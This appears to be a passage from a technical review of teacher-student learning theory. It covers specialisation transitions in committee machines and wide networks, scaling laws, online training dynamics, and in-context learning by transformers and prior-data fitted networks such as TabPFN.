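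Renumbering the teacher's hidden units doesn't change its labels. With few examples, nothing favors pairing a given student unit with one teacher unit over another, so all entries in the table are equal and the student learns only the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. Winther and colleagues found that for large k, the best committee student at this stage has k identical units, which makes it a perceptron.

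The correlation between a Gaussian field u and its sign is √(2/π) (about 0.80). The sum of many such signs has the same correlation with the sum of the fields, and both sums are nearly Gaussian. Even a student given the exact sum of the teacher's weight vectors therefore has an error rate of arccos(0.80)/π, which is 21%. The Gibbs student levels off at 28%. Raising its training temperature lowers this plateau towards 21%, as it does for unrealizable rules, but the student then needs more examples to reach the plateau.

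The Bayes-optimal error falls below 21% only if each student unit aligns with one teacher unit, which physicists call specialisation. For large k, a specialised solution first appears at 7.17 examples per weight and becomes more probable than the unspecialised one at 7.68. The Bayes-optimal error then drops from 21% to about 14%, and the Gibbs student's from 28% to about 20%. With much more data, both errors fall as 1/α, where α is the number of examples per weight, and are twice the perceptron's at the same α. These values come from the replica method.

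With two hidden units, the threshold is much lower. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) puts it at about 2 examples per input (1 per weight) for real-valued weights and 1.5 per input (0.75 per weight) for binary weights. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), Aubin and colleagues have derived this transition rigorously. Their paper, *The committee machine* (2018), also studies the gap between what can be learned from the data and what a fast algorithm achieves.

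That gap opens when specialisation is abrupt. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* considers networks that sum the outputs of smooth hidden units, in the high-temperature limit. Two units specialise gradually beyond a critical load, but three or more do so abruptly. The symmetric solution then stays locally stable past the threshold, and a student that starts there can remain there until the solution disappears at a higher load. This is the committee machine's version of the hard phase, and *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) reports that it grows with the number of hidden units.

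### Why wide networks were harder

The replica method works when a few overlaps summarise a large number of weights. If the student and teacher are committees with three hidden units each, there are nine overlaps between their units, however many inputs there are. But modern networks have hidden layers about as wide as their inputs. With 200 inputs and 100 hidden units in each network, there are 10,000 overlaps for the student's 20,000 weights, so replacing the weights by overlaps simplifies little.

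For a long time, theorists could solve only special cases. If the hidden layer is far wider than the number of examples, a standard Bayesian network behaves as a kernel method with fixed features. If the hidden units are linear, the network can compute only linear functions. The student does not recover the teacher's individual units in either case.

A different way of counting turned out to help. For Gaussian inputs, the output of a hidden unit f(w·x/√d) splits into uncorrelated parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on (its expansion in Hermite polynomials). Adding up the units gives the network a linear part, which d numbers determine, and a quadratic part, which a symmetric d × d matrix determines. The cubic part needs a three-way table. For 200 inputs, these have 200, 20,100 and about 1.35 million separate entries. For two common activation functions, the parts make up the following shares of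 the output's variance when the output weights average zero:

| Activation f(u) | Linear | Quadratic | Higher degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(2u) | 84% | 0% | 16% |
| ReLU, the larger of u and 0 | 73% | 23% | 3% |

### When examples are few

If m is about as large as d, the student can learn only the linear part, and the rest of the teacher's output looks like noise, as in the first of the learning stages that Sollich found. Camilli and colleagues proved this for a teacher with one hidden layer, Gaussian weights in both layers and a smooth, odd activation. The network is equivalent to a linear teacher whose output passes through the same final function, with extra Gaussian noise whose variance is that of the higher-degree parts. The difference between the two free energies per example is at most of order

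√[(1 + m/d)(m/k + m/d^(3/2) + 1/√d)].

When m is proportional to d, this vanishes only if the hidden layer is much wider than the input. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) report in *Statistical physics of deep learning* that a later proof covers the case where m and k are both proportional to d.

The learning curve then follows from the formula for the linear teacher. For the teacher tanh(2u), the linear part has variance 0.53 and the higher parts have variance 0.10. With label noise of variance 0.1 and two examples per input, the excess squared error is 0.23. At this scale, the excess error cannot fall below 0.10, however many examples there are per input.

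### Quadratic units

With about d² examples, the student can learn the quadratic part as well. The activation f(u) = u² isolates this step. The teacher's output is then proportional to |Wx|², where the rows of W are the weight vectors of the hidden units, so the output depends on the weights only through the d × d matrix WᵀW. Learning then means recovering this matrix from noisy values of xᵀ(WᵀW)x. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues solved the matched case in 2024 using random matrix theory, and a rigorous proof for Gaussian weights followed.

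When the teacher's output is |Wx|², the student's hidden units never specialise to individual teacher units. Multiplying W on the left by any rotation leaves the output unchanged, so even unlimited data cannot determine which rows the teacher had, and the student can predict perfectly without recovering any of them.

### As many examples as weights

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues treat general activations and several hidden layers. Each layer's width is proportional to d and the number of examples is proportional to d², so the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. The student is matched and has the teacher's architecture, and the inputs are Gaussian.

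For one hidden layer, the calculation uses two kinds of overlap. The first, R₂, measures how well the student has learned the quadratic part of the teacher, which it can do without identifying individual teacher units. The second, Q(v), is the overlap between student and teacher units whose output weight has size v. The linear part needs no overlap because d² examples determine its d numbers exactly, and the output weights need none because there are only k of them.

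The derivation of these overlaps relies on three main assumptions. The first is that, for a new input, the outputs of the teacher and of several posterior samples are jointly Gaussian. The second is that a student unit can align with at most one teacher unit. The third is that small overlaps between unpaired units contribute nothing to the cubic and higher parts. The hardest step is counting the weights that produce a given R₂, because R₂ involves products of four weights. Barbier and colleagues replace the true distribution of the quadratic matrices with a solvable one that has matching second moments.

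The result is simplest for Gaussian weights, equal output weights and an activation with no quadratic part. Let g(q) be the sum over degrees j ≥ 3 of cⱼqʲ, where cⱼ is the variance of the degree-j part. The excess error at overlap q is G(q) = g(1) − g(q). With α = m/N, the free entropy per weight is, apart from a term independent of q,

max over q of { ½[ln(1 − q) + q] − (α/2) ln(σ² + G(q)) }.

The first term is the same as in the perceptron's formula. For tanh(2u) and σ² = 0.1, solving this gives an overlap of q = 0 up to about 3.5 examples per weight. The overlap then jumps to about 0.83, and the excess error falls from 0.10 to about 0.05. The cubic part has far more entries than there are examples, but every entry is built from the same N weights, so a student that finds those weights gets the whole part right.

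With ReLU units, the error starts falling before the specialisation transition, because the student is already learning the quadratic part of the teacher's function. Teachers with binary weights and teachers with Gaussian weights have the same learning curve until the transition and different ones after it.

Unequal output weights spread the specialisation transition over a range of sample sizes. If the output weights take four values, two of each sign, the units with the larger output weights specialise first. For the activation tanh(2u) with k = d/2, the other units specialise at about ten examples per weight. If the output weights are Gaussian, there is a continuous series of transitions.

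With two hidden layers of tanh units, the second layer can't specialise until the first has. When both layers have d/2 units and the output weights are Gaussian, the second starts to specialise at about 2.8d² examples, or 3.7 per weight. For three or more layers, the calculation covers only activations with no linear or quadratic part. All layers then specialise at the same number of examples, with a lower overlap in each successive layer. Among networks with layers of width d, deeper teachers need more examples per weight.

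None of these formulas has been fully proved. Barbier and colleagues conjecture, with a partial proof, that they are exact for one hidden layer when the activation has no quadratic part. They are less sure of the cases that rely on replacing the matrices. For quadratic units narrower than about d, their equations seem to favour specialisation, which the rotation argument rules out. Their free entropy is within 1% of the rigorous value, and they suspect numerical error but can't exclude a flaw in the theory.

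### Samplers and gradient training

To test the predictions, Barbier and colleagues sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, mostly for 200 inputs and 100 hidden units. When they started the sampler at the teacher's weights, its error closely followed the predicted curve. This confirms the predicted error of a specialised student, but a real student can't start from those weights.

Starting from random weights, the sampler quickly reached the error of an unspecialised student and stayed there. When the output weights took only a few values, the time it needed to leave this plateau grew exponentially with d. The tests were inconclusive for Gaussian output weights. With two hidden layers, the sampler got stuck at a better point, where the first layer had specialised and the second had not.

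ADAM, a widely used form of gradient descent, also got stuck when minimising the training error without using the prior. With tanh units, its prediction error plateaued close to the best value possible without specialisation. With ReLU units, it plateaued at twice that value, the same as for a Gibbs student, which uses one posterior sample. Averaging s posterior samples reduces the factor from 2 to 1 + 1/s, and a ReLU student with five times as many hidden units as the teacher matched the value for s = 5. ADAM therefore seems to produce something close to a posterior sample, and extra units seem to act as extra samples. However, the student did not specialise in the time available at any width.

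### Scaling laws when some units matter more

In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) study a single hidden layer whose output weights fall as a power law, vᵢ ∝ i^(−β), and have squares that sum to 1. They leave out one unit at a time and treat the uncertainty about all the others as Gaussian noise. This argument is heuristic, like the replica method, and applies to activations with no quadratic part.

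Unit i then has a signal-to-noise ratio of

λᵢ = (m/d)·vᵢ²/(σ² + ε),

where ε is the student's excess error. Its overlap with the teacher is the q that maximises λᵢg(q) + q + ln(1 − q). This is zero up to a threshold that depends only on the activation. For tanh(2u) the threshold is about 19, and the overlap jumps there to about 0.75. As m grows, the units cross the threshold one after another, and the error falls in small steps.

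Each learned unit contributes an error of order d/m, and each unlearned one contributes vᵢ². For β above ½, the total is of order k_c·d/m, where k_c is the number of learned units. While some units remain unlearned, k_c grows as (m/d)^(1/(2β)) and the error falls as m^(1/(2β) − 1). Once m is well above k^(2β)·d, all k units are learned and the error falls as 1/m. For β = 1, halving the error takes four times as many examples while some units remain unlearned, and twice as many once all are learned. With 100 tanh(2u) units, 200 inputs and σ² = 0.01, the weakest unit becomes learnable at about 33 examples per weight.

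Nguyen and Barbier trained students of different widths with ADAM on this teacher. When data were limited, a student with all 100 units did worse than a narrower one because it fitted noise with units it couldn't learn. The best width was near k_c. Below that width, the error fell as a power law in the number of student units, with exponent 1 − 2β. At the best width, ADAM's error followed the Bayes-optimal exponents in m, up to a small gap. ADAM missed the weakest units, about 5% of the total, and the experiments don't establish whether this is because their threshold is higher for ADAM or because of the training settings.

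ADAM found strong units here because they stand out from the rest. With equal output weights it got stuck, since all the units must specialise together. Nguyen and Barbier conjecture that ADAM has its own threshold for each unit, higher by a constant factor, which would leave the exponents unchanged.

The theory also extends to two hidden layers with widths k₁ and k₂. The student learns nothing until m is of order k₁d, and above that the error is of order k₁d/m for every choice of output weights. Monte Carlo simulations agreed with the theory for both depths. But for one hidden layer, the sampler started with the first k_c units set to the teacher's, so those runs didn't test the predicted value of k_c.

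### Learning one example at a time

All these learning curves describe students after training. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) follow students during training in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*. Their teacher and student each have one hidden layer, with equal output weights and a width proportional to d. The student uses each example for only one gradient step, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

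In 1995, Saad and Solla tracked every overlap between student and teacher units in narrow networks. Wide networks have too many overlaps to track individually, so Zhou and colleagues track their distribution instead. Early in training, the overlaps look like Gaussian random numbers, and their mean and variance are enough to predict the loss. With learning rate η, the student learns the teacher's linear part after about d/η steps and its quadratic part after about d²/η. Once individual overlaps begin to stand out from the Gaussian bulk, the student is specialising and this description fails.

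The time to specialise depends on r, the lowest degree above 2 that is present in the activation. It is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. Each student unit begins with a slight preference for one of the k teacher units, and the cubic or quartic part amplifies it. The number of steps grows as

k^(1 + r/2) / [η·(log k)^((r − 2)/2)].

If the learning rate is too large, the noise from single examples overwhelms the signal. Zhou and colleagues estimate that specialisation takes on the order of k^r/(log k)^(r − 2) examples at the largest rate that avoids this. The Bayes-optimal student needs only about k². At k = d = 500, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 125 million examples for tanh (r = 3) and 250,000 for the Bayes-optimal student.

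In simulations with up to 560 inputs and units and a fixed learning rate of 0.1, specialisation times followed the first formula. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to "quadratic shielding". A student that has learned the linear and quadratic parts keeps correcting any drift in them, which cancels much of the noise. Shielding allows a learning rate about 75 times as large for ReLU, but doesn't change the exponent r.

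These polynomial times need not contradict the exponential ones that Barbier and colleagues observed. Their students reused a fixed set of about d² examples, whereas here each step uses a new example, and k³ examples are far more than d². The single-pass estimates also don't apply to repeated passes, which can speed up learning in narrower networks.

Specialisation can leave a ReLU student with fixed output weights stuck in a poor solution. Only even degrees remain to be learned, so a unit can align with a teacher unit or with its exact opposite. Tanh units can cancel each other in pairs for a while, but each eventually aligns with its teacher unit.

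### Do random weights resemble useful tasks?

The average runs over teachers with random weights, and random networks are a narrow family. Barbier and colleagues defend the setting by pointing out that neural networks can approximate very general functions, but this requires suitably chosen weights. A typical random network with tanh(2u) units is 84% linear. Its units are also unrelated to one another. If the teacher's units were shifted copies of a single pattern, as in networks for images, the hidden layer would have only d free weights instead of kd. A student with this structure built in might need a number of examples proportional to d instead of d².

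Some features of the theory seem to hold more widely. The curves before specialisation don't depend on the distribution of the weights. When the inputs were shrunken MNIST digits, the theory for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance predicted the error well, except with few examples. Barbier and colleagues also note that networks learn shallow layers before deep ones on real tasks. But random networks supply the labels in all three papers' experiments, and Zhou and colleagues call it an open challenge to recognise the stages of learning when the teacher is unknown.

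The power law in the output weights is another assumption. Nguyen and Barbier motivate it with the spectrum of natural images and the frequencies of words, but concede that neither measures how much a feature matters for a task. Matching a measured learning curve would only weakly support this assumption, since any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some β above ½. For example, the exponents of 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR10 that Spigler and colleagues measured would give β = 0.83 and β = 0.56. But the theory also predicts that if the error falls as k^(−b) with the student's width k, it falls as m^(−b/(1 + b)) with the number of examples m. Measuring both exponents on a real task would be a stronger test.

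## Networks trained on many random teachers

The calculations so far average over teachers and data sets to measure the error of a student specified in advance. The same average can also serve as a training loss. A programmer draws a teacher from the prior, uses it to label a small data set, hides one label and trains a network to predict that label from the rest. The programmer repeats this for millions of data sets, each with a new teacher. The network takes the labeled examples D and an input x, and outputs a distribution q(y | x, D). Its weights stay fixed after training, so it can adapt to a new teacher only through its computation on D. Researchers call this in-context learning.

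The loss is the average of −ln q(y | x, D) over teachers, data sets and test pairs. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, show that it splits into an entropy and a divergence, as the log loss of a single prediction does:

E[−ln q(y | x, D)] = E[entropy of p] + E[KL(p ‖ q)],

where p is the posterior predictive distribution. Training can lower only the second term, so it drives q towards p, and the gap that remains is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger D lowers the first term but doesn't by itself close this gap.

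In the example with four possible cuts and one label in ten wrong, the posterior predictive probability of label 1 at x = 0.3 was 0.46. A network that outputs 0.40 instead has an average loss 0.011 bits higher. Training the network doesn't require calculating this probability, because 46% of the sampled data sets that look like this one have label 1 at x = 0.3, which pushes the output towards 0.46.

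### Prior-data fitted networks

Müller and colleagues call these networks prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). They used transformers, which combine information from different elements of the input through a mechanism called attention. Their version ignores the order of the examples.

When the teachers came from a Gaussian process with a known covariance function, the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact posterior and improved as it trained on more data sets. When the covariance function was itself random, the posterior had no exact formula. The network had a lower loss than two standard approximations, and was over 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other. The loss differs only by a constant from the average divergence between the network's predictions and the true posterior predictive distribution, so a lower loss means a closer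 match.

TabPFN applies the idea to tables, where each row is an example, and trains on synthetic tables. The first version handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The September 2026 version, which Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes, handles a million rows and 6,000 columns. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real data sets chosen from 1,053, it leads Google's TabFM by 84 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons, and takes a tenth of the time. It also leads AutoGluon 1.6, which tunes and combines many models, by 130 points in a fifth of the time.

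The optimality argument doesn't explain this success, because the real tables don't come from the synthetic prior. The results suggest that the prior is broad enough to include teachers similar to many real ones.

### Random linear regression

Linear teachers give a stricter test, because the Bayes-optimal student is ridge regression with a known penalty. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained transformers on noiseless linear teachers with 20 Gaussian weights, drawing a new teacher for every data set. Without noise, the optimal student is least squares, and *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) reports that the networks' predictions were very similar to those of least squares. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer of moderate size can perform ridge regression on the examples in its input with nearly the Bayes-optimal error.

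These experiments place no limit on the number of teachers. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew a fixed set of M teachers and reused them throughout training, with new inputs and noise each time. Each teacher had 8 Gaussian weights, and each data set had 16 examples.

Two Bayes-optimal students serve as references. The lookup student has a uniform prior on the M training teachers. It averages their weights, with each teacher's contribution proportional to exp(−(sum of squared errors)/(2σ²)). The ridge student has the Gaussian prior from which the M teachers were drawn. The lookup student has the lowest possible training loss, but the ridge student has lower error on a new teacher.

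| Distinct teachers | Behaviour of the trained transformer |
|---|---|
| up to about 64 | matches the lookup student and does poorly on new teachers |
| about 1,000 to 16,000 | lies between the two, and moves away from ridge with more data per teacher |
| above about 32,000 | close to ridge on old and new teachers, and closer with more data per teacher |

The last row is surprising because the network could have reached a lower training loss. It was trained on 128 million data sets from 32,768 teachers, about 3,900 per teacher, yet it uses a rule that works for any linear teacher.

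The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ teachers for 8 weights, 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, growing in proportion to the number of weights. The lookup student would need exponentially many teachers to do well on new ones. The threshold was lower for a smaller transformer, between 2¹¹ and 2¹², and also for one trained with more weight decay. Below the threshold, the small transformer first approached ridge regression during training and then moved away from it towards the lookup student.

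### Why the general rule comes first

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) explains this order in a simpler model. Each teacher is a "topic", a random probability distribution over a vocabulary of K words, and each document is a sequence of words drawn independently from one of D topics. The student predicts the next word. A specialised student stores all D topics and works out which one produced the document. An in-context student ignores the topics and uses the add-one rule, which estimates a word's probability as (its count so far + 1)/(words so far + K).

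For the first strategy, the law for smooth models gives the Bayes-optimal student an average excess loss per word of about

(number of topic parameters) / (2 × number of training words).

Specialising to D topics with a vocabulary of K words takes more than about DK training words. The add-one rule belongs to a family of maps with K² parameters, and the number of words needed to estimate such a map doesn't depend on D. When there are many topics, the student can therefore learn the general rule before it can specialise. With a 64-word vocabulary and 128-word documents, specialisation begins at around 16 documents for 32 topics and around 4,096 documents for 8,192 topics.

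Both scales matched the behaviour of one-layer transformers without fitted parameters. As the training set grew, the transformers' error on new topics fell, stayed low over a range of sizes that widened with the number of topics, and rose again once the networks specialised.

The amount of data alone can't explain the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. Their 32,768 teachers have about 262,000 weights in total, and the network saw some two billion labels, or 7,800 per teacher weight. By Cagnetta and Christensen's count, this is ample for specialisation. The effects of network size and weight decay suggest that the lookup was too hard for the network to store or for training to find.

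Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, model the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two students' predictions. A student's weight increases with how well it fits the training data and decreases with its complexity. With three fitted parameters, the model predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training on tasks involving coloured balls drawn from urns, linear regression and classification. It also predicts that the time before a network switches from the general rule to the lookup grows faster than linearly with the number of teachers.

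It is not known whether the network always makes the switch eventually. Cagnetta and Christensen consider the switch inevitable as the data grow, unless something limits the network's parameters or its training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises a critical number of teachers above which the network never switches. Experiments of finite length can't easily distinguish a network that never switches from one that switches very late.

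### Exact theory for linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solve a simplified transformer with a single attention layer and no non-linear functions. Apart from a term that depends on the average squared label, its prediction is

ŷ = xᵀ Γ · (1/m) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The sum is the Hebb rule applied to the examples in D, and Γ is an N × N matrix learned in training. Fitting Γ is a ridge regression with N² parameters, in which each data set counts as one example. The theory therefore assumes that the number of training data sets grows as N², while the number of examples per data set and the number of distinct teachers grow as N. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with it.

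Without a penalty, the error diverges when the number of training data sets equals N². This is the double-descent peak of least squares, with N² in place of N. The error of ordinary transformers with non-linear attention also peaked at a number of data sets proportional to N².

Lu and colleagues detect the transition by subtracting the error on training teachers from the error on new ones. When data sets are long and numerous, this difference is proportional to 1 − κ, where κ is the number of distinct teachers divided by N, and it is zero once κ exceeds 1. The difference is positive below 1 because fewer than N teachers span only part of weight space, and training doesn't determine how Γ should act on the rest. With shorter data sets, the difference shrinks as 1/κ for large κ.

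For 8 weights, the transition in linear attention comes at 8 teachers, compared with more than 16,000 in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. Both thresholds grow in proportion to N, but they probably have different causes. Cagnetta and Christensen point out that linear attention can't represent the lookup student exactly, so its threshold doesn't mark a switch between two available strategies. The transition may also be less sharp in other architectures. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) reports no sharp transition in a one-layer model with standard non-linear attention.

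### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues call their networks non-Bayesian above the threshold because the predictions depart from the posterior under the training prior, which is uniform on M teachers. But above the threshold the networks predict much as ridge regression does, and ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for a Gaussian prior. The networks therefore behave as Bayesian students whose prior is the Gaussian from which the M teachers were drawn. Wurgaft and colleagues also treat the choice between the two priors as Bayesian.

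The usual evidence that such a network has learned Bayesian inference is that its predictions closely match those of a Bayesian student. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the gap almost vanished after three or four examples. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, object that different posteriors can give the same predictions. Suppose a teacher has two weights and the student sees the label 1 at x = (1, 1). Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior has one peak. Under a prior in which some weights are likely to be zero, it has several peaks, but its mean is still (0.5, 0.5), so comparing mean predictions can't distinguish the two posteriors.

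Aswadi and colleagues instead let the network extend a data set with its own predicted labels, then estimate the teacher from the completed data. Repeating this many times gives a sample from the network's implicit posterior, and starting from an empty data set gives its implicit prior. For a network trained on linear regression with only 8 teachers, the implicit prior matched those teachers. When the examples came from one of the 8, the implicit posterior matched the lookup student's posterior. When they came from a new teacher, it matched neither the lookup student's nor the ridge student's. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network departs from both students in that case or their method fails, since the method relies on conditions that are hard to check for a trained network.

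Other tests need no reference posterior because they check whether predictions are consistent with one another. If a Bayesian student adds examples labelled by its own predictions, its predictive distribution must stay the same on average. In *Position* (2025), PFNs became slightly too confident over the first few added examples and then stabilised, while earlier work found that language models violate the condition more clearly. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) finds violations of a related condition across the columns of a table. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) mention a non-Bayesian interpretation of PFNs as "pre-tuned untrained predictors".

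A harder test is whether Bayes' theorem also predicts a network's failures. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on sequences of 64 symbols, each standing for a pair whose two members followed independent random chains. They then secretly shuffled the symbols, which destroys the independence. A Bayesian student that still assumes independence should keep losing 2.237 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knows the source. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian student lost 2.299 bits more and the transformer 2.309. In another test, replacing both chains midway through a sequence should add 0.345 bits of loss, twice as much as replacing one, and it added 0.350 for the transformer.

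When the assignment of pairs to symbols changed from one sequence to the next, two-layer networks had an excess loss of about 0.14 bits, no better than the 0.12 bits of a student that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040 bits, close to the Bayes-optimal 0.038. These experiments support the limited claim that a large enough network, trained long enough on fresh teachers, behaves like the Bayesian student for its training prior, even where that student is wrong. They provide less evidence about language models, because nobody knows their prior over tasks.

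### Teachers outside the training prior

When a teacher is unlikely under the training prior, even an exact Bayesian student has extra prediction error because its prior is wrong, and KL(Q‖P) bounds this extra error. The network may also approximate that student poorly, because the divergence it was trained to reduce is an average over the prior and gives unlikely data sets almost no weight.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) bounds the error on test teachers by the error under the training prior, multiplied by the largest ratio of the test density to the training density. For teachers with a single weight, a standard Gaussian training prior and a Gaussian test distribution with standard deviation 0.5, this factor is 3.9 if the test mean is 1 and about 800 if it is 3. A prior with heavier tails keeps the factor smaller but raises the error on typical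 teachers.

The models so far draw the inputs independently of the teacher. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) shows that common PFN priors for tabular data make the two dependent. A PFN can therefore learn from unlabelled rows, including the ones it has to predict. But if the real data lie outside the prior, the network may favour teachers that fit the inputs well and the labels badly.

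*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) lists real data sets that fall outside a PFN's training prior. Some have too many rows, columns or classes. In others, the test rows come from a later period or from a group, such as a hospital, that is missing from the training rows. Prior Labs report that tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on grouped, temporal and very large tables. But TabPFN-3.5 matches the best alternatives on grouped and temporal tables with at most 100,000 rows, after Prior Labs added tables whose test rows come from a new group to the synthetic prior.
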